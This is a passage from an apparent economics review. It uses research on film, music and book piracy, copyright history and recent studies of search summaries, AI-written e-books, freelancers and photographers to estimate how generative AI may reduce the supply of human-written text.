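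Tax records are consistent with this. Uttar Pradesh taxed entertainment, and until 1990 nearly all of that tax came from cinema tickets. Inflation-adjusted receipts were almost 20 per cent lower in 1990 than in 1983, although the state's population had grown.

Every available count of the films had a flaw, so Telang and Waldfogel used four of them and compared each with the two measures of revenue.

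| Count of new Indian films | Main flaw | Estimated supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Censor board's yearly totals | Includes dubbed versions and re-certified films | 0.51 and 0.58 |
| Censor board's records of single films | Lacks some regional offices in the 1980s and 1990s | 0.65 and 0.70 |
| IMDb listings | May miss older films | 0.14 and 0.23 |
| Films in four languages always certified in Mumbai | Covers a small part of the industry | 0.71 and 0.79 |

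All four counts rise from 1960 to 1985, fall until the late 1990s and rise again after 2000. Producers did not make up for the smaller number with better films, since the ratings of the leading Hindi films also fell. India's economy and population kept growing throughout, and film production rose steadily in the United States, Britain and France, so a general slump or a worldwide loss of interest in cinema is unlikely to explain the decline.

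The evidence still has weaknesses. The fifty years of figures cover only one fall and one recovery, so anything else that changed in the mid-1980s and again around 2000 could have caused both. The revenue measures account for 4 to 33 per cent of the variation in the number of films. The ratings and the Uttar Pradesh tax receipts both began to fall around 1983, two years before the period Telang and Waldfogel treat as the start of piracy, although the first video shops also opened in the early 1980s.

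Television may also have reduced cinema revenue by letting people watch legal programmes at home. Colour broadcasts began in 1982, and 23 million households had a set by 1989. A shift to television would weaken the claim that piracy caused the loss of revenue. It would matter less for the elasticity, which measures how producers respond to lost income whatever its source. Telang and Waldfogel seem to have become more cautious. In their 2014 draft they called the results "affirmative evidence" that stronger protection leads to more creation, but in the published version they call them "suggestive evidence" from a case study.

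### Why Hollywood responded less

Film output seems to have responded much less to revenue in Hollywood than in India, where production appears to have dropped when revenue fell. Between 1980 and 2007 the major Hollywood studios' revenue grew from $9.2 billion to $42.9 billion in constant dollars, largely through video, television and exports, but their annual releases rose only from about 175 in the early 1980s to about 205 in the early 2000s. Telang and Waldfogel estimate an implied supply elasticity of about 0.05, roughly a tenth of the Indian figure.

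Part of the explanation is that the cost of a Hollywood film depends on what it can earn. Studios compete for the most famous actors, who receive $20 million or more for a film, so much of any extra revenue goes to them. If revenue fell, the studios could pay them less and still make the film. Indian films cost far less, and Telang and Waldfogel suggest that their producers had fewer such payments to cut, so lost revenue meant fewer films. They add that the number of cinema screens may have limited how many films Hollywood could usefully release.

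The entry rule is consistent with this if costs change with income. In the worked example, a 30 per cent loss of income would not stop any work from being made if every cost also fell by 30 per cent. The effect on any trade then depends on who receives the money above the bare cost of making the work, and whether they would accept less. A star earning $20 million could take a large pay cut and still prefer acting to other work, while a camera operator on an ordinary wage would be more likely to leave.

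Piracy might also change which films producers make without changing the total number. Danaher and Smith, whose research centre receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association, point out that major studios can finance their own films and guarantee distribution. Independent producers must persuade outside investors, often with little more than a script and a director. If piracy lowers the rewards, investors should abandon risky independent films first, and audiences would lose films such as *Pan's Labyrinth*. This is plausible, but Telang and Waldfogel report that production costs have fallen so much since 2005 that the number of new independent films in the United States has grown roughly tenfold.

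### When governments create or extend copyright

Giorcelli and Moser (2020) studied the opposite of piracy, the introduction of copyright, in Italian opera. Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to some Italian states and not to others. Lombardy and Venetia came under French rule early enough to adopt France's copyright law in 1801, while states that France took over after 1804 received the new French civil code, which did not include copyright. The timing depended on battles rather than on the state of local opera. Because the later states also came under French rule but did not get copyright, they help to separate the effect of copyright from the other effects of French rule.

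Composers in the states with copyright wrote significantly more new operas, and better ones, judged by their popularity at the time and how long they stayed in performance. This is stronger evidence than the Indian case that money can affect how much people create, since copyright was introduced on a known date and neighbouring states provide a comparison. It cannot be used to calculate an elasticity, however, because it compares having copyright with lacking it and does not measure how much each composer's income rose.

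Later extensions of copyright in Italy had little effect on the number of operas, and British and American extensions also added little or no new work. Extensions do little because the extra income arrives so late. In 1998 the United States lengthened copyright from 50 to 70 years after the author's death. If a novelist dies 30 years after writing a book, the book now gets 100 years of protection instead of 80. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar received 80 years from now is worth about two cents today. If the book earns the same amount every year, the extension raises the present value of its expected income by about 1.3 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.7, that would increase the number of books by less than 1 per cent. The real gain would be smaller still, since few books sell for a century.

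The two findings suggest that creators respond to money they can expect within a few years, and hardly at all to money their grandchildren might receive. Piracy reduces current income, so it is closer to losing basic copyright protection than to losing the last 20 years of its term.

### A range of elasticities

The only direct estimates here of the elasticity of new works with respect to income range from 0.05 for Hollywood to 0.79, the highest figure for India. If income across a trade fell by 32 per cent, as in the water article, these estimates would imply between about 2 and 25 per cent fewer new works. Piracy research therefore supports the premise that lost income reduces new work, but leaves the size of the reduction uncertain.

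More data on music would not narrow the range much, because the unknown is how many albums musicians would have released if recording had become cheaper and nobody had pirated anything. American releases rose by 124 per cent between 2000 and 2007. If cheaper recording alone would have raised them by 130 per cent, income lost to piracy prevented about 3 per cent of the albums that would otherwise have been released. If cheaper recording would have tripled releases, lost income prevented a quarter. Both possibilities are consistent with the number of releases and with Waldfogel's indices, which measure how good the music was, not how good it could have been.

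Researchers could estimate the missing number by comparing creators whose costs fell a lot with those whose costs hardly changed, but they would need cost data for individual creators. Without that data, they depend on episodes like the Indian one, in which income fell and costs did not change. Those episodes are rare because the technologies that make copying easy usually make production cheaper too, as generative AI does for text.

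## How far the piracy record applies to generated text

Smith (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Michael D. Smith*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the economics of Napster-era piracy apply to generative AI. In the early 2000s, many technology companies and pirate platforms argued that file sharing would not reduce sales and was unlikely to harm creativity, and that laws against it would fail and stifle innovation. Smith said he now hears the same claims about AI training. In response, he cited his reviews with Danaher and Telang, which found that piracy lowers creators' income, that lower income reduces investment in new work, and that legislation can reverse the harm.

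Piracy research supports the claim about income more firmly than the other two, because estimates of how much new work disappears vary widely and economists still dispute how long enforcement keeps working. Much of the testimony also concerns developers who took training books from pirate sites, rather than how readers respond to generated text.

Smith argues that generative AI can cause a harm that piracy never did, because developers can use people's past work to build tools that flood the market with substitutes for their future work. He expects emerging artists to suffer most, because generative AI has already replaced entry-level workers in other trades. He also warns that AI firms risk driving out the authors, musicians and programmers their output depends on.

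### Uses that replace sales and uses that add to them

In the collection that Lutes edited, Smith and Telang distinguish uses that replace a sale from uses that add to existing sales. Napster relied on this distinction in 2000, when it told a US appeals court that its service had not reduced the value of the record companies' copyrights. On that view, people who downloaded songs would not otherwise have bought them. AI developers now argue that training does not harm the commercial interests of the people whose work they use.

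Smith and Telang expect some uses of AI to replace sales and others not to, as with piracy, where most estimates of the displacement rate fall between zero and one. They consider both extremes unlikely. If no use replaced a sale, writers would lose no income, and any licence fee would leave them earning more than before AI. If every use replaced a sale and developers paid nothing, money would pass from writers to developers and perhaps to their customers, and people would write less or write worse.

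A newspaper loses a reader when someone accepts the model's answer instead of opening the article, not when the article is copied into a training set, so researchers have to count lost readings per answer rather than per article copied. The same tool can also either replace paid work or make new work possible. A singer who generates a song she would otherwise have commissioned takes income from a songwriter. Reimers and Waldfogel, in the same collection, also imagine a singer who cannot afford a good songwriter, whose generated song displaces no commission and gives listeners a record that would not otherwise exist.

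### A copy of one work and a rival to a whole category

A pirated e-book contains the same novel as the paid one, so a reader who has it seldom needs to buy the novel. A generated thriller is a different book, which someone waiting for a favourite author's next novel will probably not accept instead, though someone who wants any thriller for a long flight might. Piracy displaced the most sales where the free version closely resembled the paid one, which suggests that generated text should displace fewer sales per use than piracy did. The exceptions are likely to be kinds of writing that people read for information and not for the author.

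The pattern of new e-books on Amazon fits this. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran detection software on samples of new titles and found AI most often in travel and computing books, and least often in comics and graphic novels. The peak monthly number of new travel titles was nine times as high in 2025 as in 2022. These figures show which kinds of books people publish with AI, but not which authors have lost sales to it.

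Generated text is a looser substitute for a book than a pirated copy is, so it takes fewer sales from each work but competes with many more works. Pirates can copy only existing novels, and they mostly copy the popular ones. A model can produce a thriller that competes with every thriller on sale, including those that nobody would bother to pirate. Takedown notices raised sales of e-books that had been pirated, but they would not help an author here because there is no copy to take down. A pirated novel may also win its author a fan, whereas a generated thriller usually doesn't lead readers to the authors whose work trained the model.

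Readers may lose less when generated text discourages writers than when piracy does. If piracy stops someone from writing a novel, readers lose both the novel and its free copies, but if competition from generated novels stops her, they still have the generated ones. Developers who want human-written text lose a novel in both cases.

Piracy also doesn't add to the number of works on sale, whereas a model lets one person publish hundreds. One service that Reimers and Waldfogel mention advertises that it can produce a formatted book in under half an hour, and Amazon now limits how many titles an author can upload in a day. An author therefore competes with generated books for a place in search results even if none of her readers has ever used a chatbot.

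### Credit and payment

A pirated song usually still carries the singer's name, which helps explain how musicians could make up for some lost record sales by giving concerts. A model's answer may use a newspaper's reporting without naming the newspaper, which loses both the reader and the chance to impress her. Naming the newspaper can also hurt it. Smith and Telang point out that readers may blame the newspaper when a summary garbles its story, which weakens its incentive to invest in accuracy. AI may therefore be a greater threat than piracy to people who write for recognition, such as a blogger who might welcome copies of her post that carry her name but gains nothing from a summary that omits it.

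Copyright owners should find it easier to get payment from AI developers than they did from pirates. Joshua Gans explains in the same collection that pursuing a few large infringers is usually cheaper than pursuing many small ones. US law limited the liability of internet providers and hosting sites for what their users copied, which left owners to pursue the users. The best-known language models, by contrast, come from a few companies that can afford to pay.

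Smith cites a count of more than 70 licensing contracts between AI companies and copyright owners as proof that a market can work. He sees two obstacles to a better market. A company that buys a licence for one book weakens its legal argument that it needs no licence for the others. Sellers also have little leverage over a buyer who can take the text anyway, just as musicians had little over platforms that hosted unlicensed copies. Smith suggests that Spotify and Netflix might not exist if the courts had ruled for Napster, though this can't be tested.

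### How publishers earned money from photocopies

Sellers can sometimes earn money from copies they never sold, which economists call indirect appropriation. Liebowitz's *Copying and Indirect Appropriability* (1985) showed how this worked for academic journals. Readers did most of their copying in libraries, and the more they wanted to copy a journal, the more it was worth to a library, so publishers could charge libraries more than individual subscribers.

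Liebowitz compared the 1959 and 1982 prices of 80 economics journals. Publishers began charging libraries more than individuals soon after photocopiers became popular in libraries, and the gap was widest for the most-copied journals. Libraries also spent more on journals relative to books, and publishers launched many new journals. Liebowitz concluded that photocopying had not harmed publishers. But the most-copied journals are probably also the ones libraries need most, which may explain part of the price gap.

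Other economists then applied the idea so widely that Liebowitz (2005), in *Economists’ Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy*, objected and set out the conditions it needs:

- The benefit of the copy must reach, at least in part, the person who bought the original.
- Buyers must make similar numbers of copies, so that one higher price suits them all.
- Failing that, the seller must be able to charge more for the originals that people copy most.

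The seller can profit from copying only if the buyer benefits from it and one of the other two conditions also holds. Suppose 100 people would each pay $10 for a CD and another $3 to be able to tape it for the car. The seller can charge $13 and keep every customer. If one buyer makes 100 tapes and the rest make none, a price of $13 drives away the other 99, while a price of $10 earns nothing from the tapes. The seller can then profit from the tapes only by charging the heavy copier a separate price, as the publishers did with libraries. File sharing doesn't meet the first condition, because downloaders neither pay nor know the stranger whose copy they download.

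Even when people do sell their copies, competition can keep the publisher from profiting from those sales. Waldman (2013), in *What Limits Indirect Appropriability?*, models a market with one publisher and two customers, where each customer values a book at $20 and a copy costs $1 to make. If the publisher can commit to selling only one book, it can charge $39, since the buyer gets $20 of reading and makes $19 by selling a copy to the other customer. If the publisher cannot make that commitment, it will try to sell to the other customer too. The two sellers then undercut each other until the price falls to $1, and the first buyer will pay no more than the $20 the book is worth to her. Waldman concludes that indirect appropriation is important for libraries but has little effect in many other markets.

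An AI developer is more like a library than a file sharer. Some of its users pay for subscriptions, so the developer receives part of the value of its answers, and a newspaper could charge it more than it charges a reader. But libraries had to buy a journal before anyone could copy it, and a developer can copy an article from the open web for free. Smith and Telang observe that developers typically buy licences for text they cannot easily collect, such as articles behind a paywall.

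Competition also limits what a newspaper can charge. If ten newspapers report the same rise in water bills, a developer needs only one of them, so each has a reason to undercut the others. A newspaper could charge more for an investigation that no other newspaper carried out. Indirect appropriation is therefore likely to benefit owners of distinctive text that developers cannot get free, and to do little for a blogger on the open web.

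Smith and Telang argue that a publisher now funded by advertising has a reason to put its articles behind a paywall, because doing so forces developers to negotiate. This reason applies even if the publisher has lost no readers because of training. Developers could then lose access to new writing even if people write as much as ever, and ordinary readers would lose access too.

### Cheaper recording and cheaper writing

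For training data, the most important difference from piracy is that generative AI can replace human writing. After Napster, falling costs offset lost revenue, and musicians released more albums than before. Cheap recording software replaced expensive studios, but people still wrote and sang the songs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 possible works, creators made 500 at first, 286 after losing 30 per cent of their income, and 643 once costs had also halved. Suppose the works are books, and the cost of a book falls from $50,000 to $25,000 only if a model drafts it. Readers would still get 643 books. But only 286 authors could cover the cost of writing unaided, and each of them would keep $25,000 more by using the model. Depending on how many still chose to write without it, between none and 286 of the books would be human-written, down from 500. Waldfogel's reassurance would then hold for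 readers, who would have more books to choose from, but not for developers who need human-written text.

The result depends on which part of the work the model makes cheaper. If a reporter uses a model to transcribe interviews but writes the article herself, lower costs lead to more human-written text, just as lower recording costs led to more music. Many authors also don't plan to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them self-published, in which 45 per cent used AI to assist with their work and 48 per cent had no plans to. Of those who did not use it, more than three quarters thought it unethical.

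E-books on Amazon have so far followed neither pattern. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, when Reimers and Waldfogel detected AI in over 60 per cent of new titles. That leaves roughly 120,000 titles a month without detected AI, and they judge that the number of human-written books has been stable. Lower production costs gave readers many more books, but few people read most of them.

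Readers may also gain less from generated text than listeners gained after Napster, when the extra albums included unexpected hits. Reimers and Waldfogel warn in Lutes's collection that AI may produce formulaic work that crowds out riskier experiments. They accept that AI could instead lead to more experimentation if people supply the unusual ideas and AI makes them quicker to carry out.

### When lower costs outweigh lost readers

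Krasowski's draft economics paper *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (2026) models how AI affects creators' decisions to publish online. Internet users choose between a chatbot and the web, and those who choose the web pick a site based on its quality and their own tastes. A creator publishes if the income from the site's share of users covers a fixed cost. AI draws some users away from the web but also reduces that cost.

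Krasowski writes φ for the strength of the AI, which sends a share φ ÷ (1 + φ) of users to the chatbot, and η for the proportion by which AI cuts creators' costs. All sites together then earn 1 ÷ (1 + φ) of their former income, and each costs 1 − η as much as before. Creators keep entering until the weakest site only just breaks even, which gives

supply with AI = supply without AI ÷ [(1 − η) × (1 + φ)].

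Supply therefore rises only if the percentage cut in costs is larger than the percentage of users AI takes. If φ is one third, the chatbot takes a quarter of users. The number of sites then falls by about 6 per cent if AI cuts costs by 20 per cent, and rises by 25 per cent if it cuts them by 40 per cent.

These changes are probably too large. If costs stay the same, losing a quarter of users means a quarter fewer sites, so the model has a supply elasticity of one. The highest estimate from film was 0.79. If creators respond equally to changes in income and in cost, a lower elasticity would make the rises and falls smaller without changing the point where a rise becomes a fall.

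In Krasowski's model, the quality of what people read need not follow the number of sites. The chatbot combines everything online into its answers. While it is weak, improving it lowers average quality, because users leave good sites for poor answers and cheaper publishing mainly adds poor sites. Once it is strong enough, further improvement raises quality, eventually above its level without AI. Under the model's assumptions, this happens even if AI does not reduce creators' costs, so readers could be better off while the number of sites keeps falling.

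The result is less reassuring than it looks, because Krasowski's model takes the AI's strength as given. A shrinking web leaves the chatbot fewer sources to combine but does not slow the AI's improvement, so the model leaves out the possibility that future AI systems need the missing writing. It also treats AI-drafted sites as equal to human-written ones. Krasowski acknowledges that the model also ignores links that send chatbot users back to the original sites, which would soften the loss of readers, and AI summaries on search pages, which would deepen it. He has not yet estimated the model on data.

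### An illustrative forecast for paid writing

A forecast of human-written text has to allow both for works that people never make and for works that a model helps to write. For paid writing, a simple version is

remaining human text = (1 − income lost)^elasticity × share still written unaided.

The first part is the share of works that writers still produce after losing income, and the second is the share of those works that they write without a model. The result compares human-written output with what it would have been without generative AI.

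Piracy studies can supply the first two inputs, assuming AI takes as much income from writers as piracy took from other creators. Piracy research has no counterpart to the share of text written without AI.

| Case | Income lost | Supply elasticity | Works left after lost income | Share still written unaided | Human text remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 3.5% | 0.05 | 99.8% | 90% | 90% |
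| Middle | 31% | 0.5 | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| High loss | 64% | 0.79 | 45% | 30% | 13% |

The low case takes its income loss from Rob and Waldfogel's survey of students who seldom pirated films, and its elasticity from Hollywood. The middle case uses Telang and Waldfogel's smaller estimate of the fall in Indian film revenue and an elasticity near the middle of their range. The high case combines the highest Indian elasticity with Yue's estimate for Chinese cinemas, which is the largest in the piracy literature but doubtful.

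The 90 and 60 per cent shares are based on Reimers and Waldfogel's findings from eight Amazon subcategories. Between 2023 and 2025, AI appeared in about 10 per cent of new books by authors who had published before 2023, and in more than 40 per cent of those by newer authors. The middle case therefore assumes that paid writers in general come to use AI as much as newer authors do. The 30 per cent share in the high case is purely an assumption. All these shares may be too high, because the detection software checked only a 1,000-word preview of each book.

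The share has to describe people who would have been writing anyway. Fewer than 40 per cent of new e-books were free of AI in late 2025, but the number of human-written books had not fallen. The total had grown because of the AI books, so using the figure for all new e-books would wrongly suggest that most human writing had vanished.

In the low and middle cases, the use of AI removes more human text than lost income does. In the middle case, lost income cancels 17 per cent of works, and the use of AI then removes another 33 per cent of the original total. When one input changes at a time in the middle case, the unaided share has the largest effect. The remaining text falls from 59 to 45 per cent as the elasticity rises from 0.05 to 0.79, and from 59 to 36 per cent as the income loss rises from 3.5 to 64 per cent. It falls from 75 to 25 per cent as the unaided share drops from 90 to 30 per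 cent. Better piracy research would therefore narrow this forecast less than better evidence on how many paid writers use models to draft their work.

Some evidence points to a smaller loss than any of the three cases. Reimers's study of e-book piracy, which is closer to paid writing than the film studies, implies a loss of about 12 per cent of sales. Using that figure would raise the middle case from 50 to 56 per cent. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel report that authors active before AI arrived have released more books, while their output without AI has stayed level. On that measure, human text remains at about 100 per cent, but the figures cover only about three years, and the Indian film industry took fifteen years to reach its low point.

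The formula also leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Writers who use models only for research or transcription may write more text themselves, which could raise the total. Lost income may also push writers towards AI. A newspaper that has lost a third of its readers has more reason to let a model draft its articles, so heavy losses of income and a low unaided share could easily occur together.

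## Income and output of paid writers and artists since 2022

The illustrative forecast based its income losses on those from piracy. Researchers have also begun to measure the effects of generative AI directly. Losing readers can reduce income, which can in turn reduce the number of new works, but most studies measure only one of the three, and each can change without the others. A newspaper can lose visitors and keep its revenue if few of them subscribed or looked at advertisements. It can also lose revenue and still publish as many articles, perhaps by closing an office.

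### Clicks lost to Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear on the results page, usually above the links. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how these summaries affect clicks. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 American Chrome users, who installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it removed every overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. More than 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

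Google produced an overview for about 42 per cent of the searches. The table gives the average number of clicks to outside websites, leaving out advertisements.

| Type of search | Clicks per search with overviews left in place | Clicks per search with overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| The overview was at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| The overview was lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
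| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38 per cent on the searches where they appeared. As a check on the method, the last row covers pages where the extension had nothing to remove, and there the two groups behaved almost alike. People also searched equally often with and without overviews, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

In a later summary of the revised study, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8 per cent. They also checked Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors, and found that people who clicked through from a page with an overview stayed no longer than others. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8 per cent of clicks.

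The loss across all searches is smaller, because most searches produce no overview. If overviews appear on 42 per cent of searches, average clicks fall by about 16 per cent, from 0.622 to 0.525 per search. SISTRIX, a company that sells search data, estimates in *AI Overviews in Germany* that the loss there is 6.6 per cent of clicks. The loss ranges from just over 1 per cent for recipe sites to 24 per cent for the worst-hit category.

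The experiment also gives a rough displacement rate for a single article. The first ordinary link received 0.12 clicks per search when an overview stood at the top of the page and 0.23 when there was none, so the website in that position lost 0.11 visits per overview. The water article needed a rate below 0.25 to make a profit, and the example assumed 0.4. At 0.11, the newspaper would lose 2,200 readers instead of 8,000 over 20,000 generated answers, and the article would still earn $684 against a cost of $600.

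This rate covers only desktop computers and leaves out people who have switched from search engines to chatbots. The extension sent a third group in the experiment to Google's conversational AI Mode. That group clicked on publishers' links much less than the others did, but so many of its members dropped out or evaded the extension that the comparison is unreliable.

### Why another study found stable traffic

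*Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, by Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, uses weekly visits to a large number of websites to compare places where Google introduced its AI features at different times. In his study for the European Parliament, Peukert reports an early result that total traffic to news outlets in the United States remained stable after AI Overviews arrived there, compared with traffic in the European Union, where Google had not yet introduced them. When ChatGPT began to include links in its answers, news outlets received more visits and page views, although each visitor looked at fewer pages.

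Both findings can be right, because Agarwal and Sen counted clicks per search while Duch-Brown and colleagues counted visits from every source. If a newspaper gets a third of its visits from Google and loses 16 per cent of those, its total traffic falls by only about 5 per cent, which is easy to miss among the normal variations in news traffic.

The kind of website matters too. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks to all kinds of sites, whereas the result Peukert reports is for news. Pages with weather, television listings and horoscopes are the most exposed, and searches for hard news have suffered less, according to askstudies' *News publishers expect search traffic to drop 43% by 2029* (2026), which summarises a report by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre.

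Duch-Brown and colleagues offer another reason in their model. People can decide from a summary whether a page is worth opening, so a smaller share of them click. But if AI features lead more people to look things up, total visits can still rise. Agarwal and Sen found no such increase in searches, but they followed people who already used Google heavily, and only for two weeks.

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the browsing of a representative American panel from 2019 to 2024, found that people visited more distinct websites after they started using language models, and that most used the models alongside a search engine. But people may take up a new tool just when they have more to look up, so the models may not have caused the extra browsing.

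The dates probably also explain part of the disagreement. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Google's contribution to traffic at major news publishers had held steady. The figures came from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites. They were quite different a few months later, when Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported that publishers' page views from Google Search fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots still supplied less than 1 per cent of page views.

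Overviews are unlikely to account for all of that 34 per cent. The experiment implies a loss of about 16 per cent of clicks, some of which must have occurred before December 2024, because Google had already introduced overviews in the United States by then. According to the Reuters Institute report, overviews appear on only about 10 per cent of American results pages, which would reduce the implied loss to less than 4 per cent. Chatbots may have replaced some searches, and Google often changes how it ranks websites. People may also have searched for news unusually often in the weeks after the November 2024 presidential election.

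### Publishers' revenue and jobs

Total traffic to publishers fell by 6 per cent, much less than search traffic, according to Neowin's report on the same Chartbeat figures. The fall was smaller because publishers found readers by other means. Larger ones turned to email newsletters and to readers who come straight to their sites. Small publishers lost the most search traffic and have fewer other ways to find readers.

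Estimates of the income lost with web traffic depend on the advertising rates assumed. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that a commercial site with the same drop in visits would lose between $10.8 million and $37.1 million a year.

Direct evidence on revenue is weaker than evidence on clicks. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* collects publishers' own accounts of losing 20, 30 and in some cases 90 per cent of their traffic and revenue over a year. Publishers with heavy losses have more reason to talk to the trade press, so these accounts show how much one company can lose but not how much is typical.

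UCLA Anderson Review reports that search traffic to Business Insider, an American news site, fell by 55 per cent and that the company cut 21 per cent of its staff. The pattern across the industry is less clear. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), a study of publishers' hiring and page content, found no evidence that language models were replacing editorial jobs, according to MediaPost, and found that editorial and production work made up a growing share of new job listings. But that share can rise while the total number of listings falls, and listings do not record redundancies.

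The same researchers found no increase in the amount of text large publishers produced. Instead, the publishers added more images, video, other rich content and advertising technology. A publisher that loses visitors may find it more profitable to earn more from each remaining visitor than to commission more articles.

Publishers surveyed by the Reuters Institute expect search traffic to fall by 43 per cent by 2029. Under the entry rule, producers compare expected income with cost, so a forecast like that could lead an editor to cancel work now, even if this year's revenue has held up.

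### Novels that earn less

Researchers have measured both income and output for books, and so far the two have moved in different directions. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran AI-detection software on the full text of each novel and matched the novels to daily sales records.

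Novels in which the software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20 per cent of the sample but earned 11 per cent of the revenue in the launch period (advance orders and the first 90 days on sale). Those with no detected AI made up 63 per cent of the sample and earned 73 per cent of the revenue. But the AI novels' share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026, and the most successful one earned $643,000 on about 80,000 sales.

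Chakrabarty and colleagues call the effect on other authors dilution, meaning that the number of titles grows faster than spending on them. The number of novels that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold, while quarterly revenue grew about 9-fold. These figures exaggerate the effect. The sample has no books from before 2023, so both totals start near zero and would have grown quickly anyway. Novels also sell less as they age, which lowers average revenue per novel as the sample gets older.

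Comparing launch periods avoids both problems. In seven of the eight genres, novels without detected AI that came out in 2025 earned less on average than those that came out in 2023. The exception was fantasy and horror, where earnings rose by 35 per cent and AI appeared latest and was least common. Dilution would produce this pattern, although readers' tastes could also have moved towards fantasy.

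Human authors also held fewer of the bestseller places where AI novels were most common. Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the 25 best-selling novels in their sample for each genre and week. Novels without detected AI took 88 per cent of those places in the genres and months with the least AI, and 63 per cent in those with the most. Some of that difference arises because a genre with more AI novels has more of them that could reach the top.

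The fall was steeper in genres where many titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Every new title in the library competes for the same subscribers. Because they pay a flat fee, subscribers also pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, which may help AI-generated novels find their first readers.

### Books that authors still write

Falling income per novel has not yet reduced the number of human-written books, which has stayed stable on Amazon. People do not seem to read them less, either. Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books from 2023 to 2025 received about as many ratings as earlier ones, after adjusting for how long each book had been on sale.

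Books with detected AI received about 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books of the same category and month. Most of this gap arose because authors whose earlier books had attracted few readers were the most likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35 to 40 per cent of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, so competition from AI books is becoming stronger.

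Readers have gained a little from AI-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the full set of new books was worth more to readers than the human-written books alone, by 0.4 per cent for books released in 2023 and 7.2 per cent for those released in 2025. The 200 most-read books in each category and month did not improve. Most of the benefit came from additional books of middling popularity.

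The rise in established authors' output doesn't necessarily contradict the lower earnings that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, because the two studies cover different things. Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings across all kinds of e-books, and ratings don't show what a buyer paid. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue in genre fiction alone, where generated novels compete most directly with human ones.

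Authors may also react slowly. A novelist who published a book in 2025 may have started it when sales were better, so lower earnings might not reduce the number of human-written books until later.

### Freelance writers and translators

Freelancers lose income more directly. Peukert summarises several studies of online freelance marketplaces, which found that demand for translation, writing and graphic design has fallen since generative AI arrived, as have freelancers' employment and earnings. These marketplaces record jobs and payments, so researchers don't have to infer the loss from website visits.

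A lost commission also removes human text immediately. A novelist who earns less may still write the next novel, but a copywriter seldom writes a client's product description unpaid. If the client has a model write it, a generated page replaces a human-written one. This lowers the earlier formula's share of text that people write unaided, however strongly writers respond to income.

Much of this work is commercial copy, which may be less useful to future models than reporting or expert advice. Its loss matters more if the same freelancers also write other things. A translator who earns a living from business documents and translates poetry in the evenings may have to give up the poetry if the business work disappears.

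Demand has shifted as well as fallen. Peukert cites research that found freelance jobs for AI-related programming grew by 24 per cent and jobs for building chatbots nearly tripled. These jobs suit programmers, so they do little to help most translators.

### Photographers who held back their work

Creators may publish less because they lose customers or viewers to generated work, or because they object to developers training on what they publish. The best evidence on both comes from pictures, because art websites record every upload and its date.

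The clearest case of withholding comes from Unsplash, where photographers share pictures that anyone may use for free. In August 2020 the site released a set of 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the set with others on the site. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the affected photographers left at a higher rate than the others, and those who stayed uploaded about 40 per cent fewer pictures a month.

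Lost customers cannot explain the early part of this fall, because the pictures were already free and image generators that could compete with them did not become widely available until 2022. The photographers' later choices also suggest that they minded the use of their work. In October 2022, Unsplash started a paid service whose licence forbids AI training. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, affected photographers were three times as likely as others to join it.

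Money may still have played a part. Photographers with professional equipment reduced their uploads more than amateurs did, and the effect grew after August 2022, when tools such as Stable Diffusion made image generation familiar. Some photographers may have held back pictures to avoid helping train models that could compete with them. Nobody asked them why, so it's unclear whether they acted from that fear or simply objected to unpaid use.

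The photographers' activity on Instagram did not change, which suggests that they kept taking pictures but gave fewer of them to Unsplash. If so, the loss to developers is openly licensed training data, and the public is missing only free copies of work that may still exist elsewhere.

The remaining uploads were also less useful as training data, because they resembled existing pictures more closely. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the rate of new uploads. That estimate assumes that everyone would have reacted as the affected photographers did. But the affected photographers were those whose work the site's editors had selected, and successful photographers reacted more strongly than others.

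Some other cases mix the two causes. Peukert and colleagues describe research by Lin on the art site DeviantArt, where artists published 22 per cent less after the site added an AI image generator. The artists then had both new competition on their own site and something to protest against. Huang and others studied two Asian platforms, Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom. Creators became less active after Lofter introduced AI tools. Graffiti Kingdom banned such tools, and creators who stayed there then posted more, but those with copyright concerns posted less. A ban can remove the competition, but it may not restore the trust of people who think developers have already taken their work.

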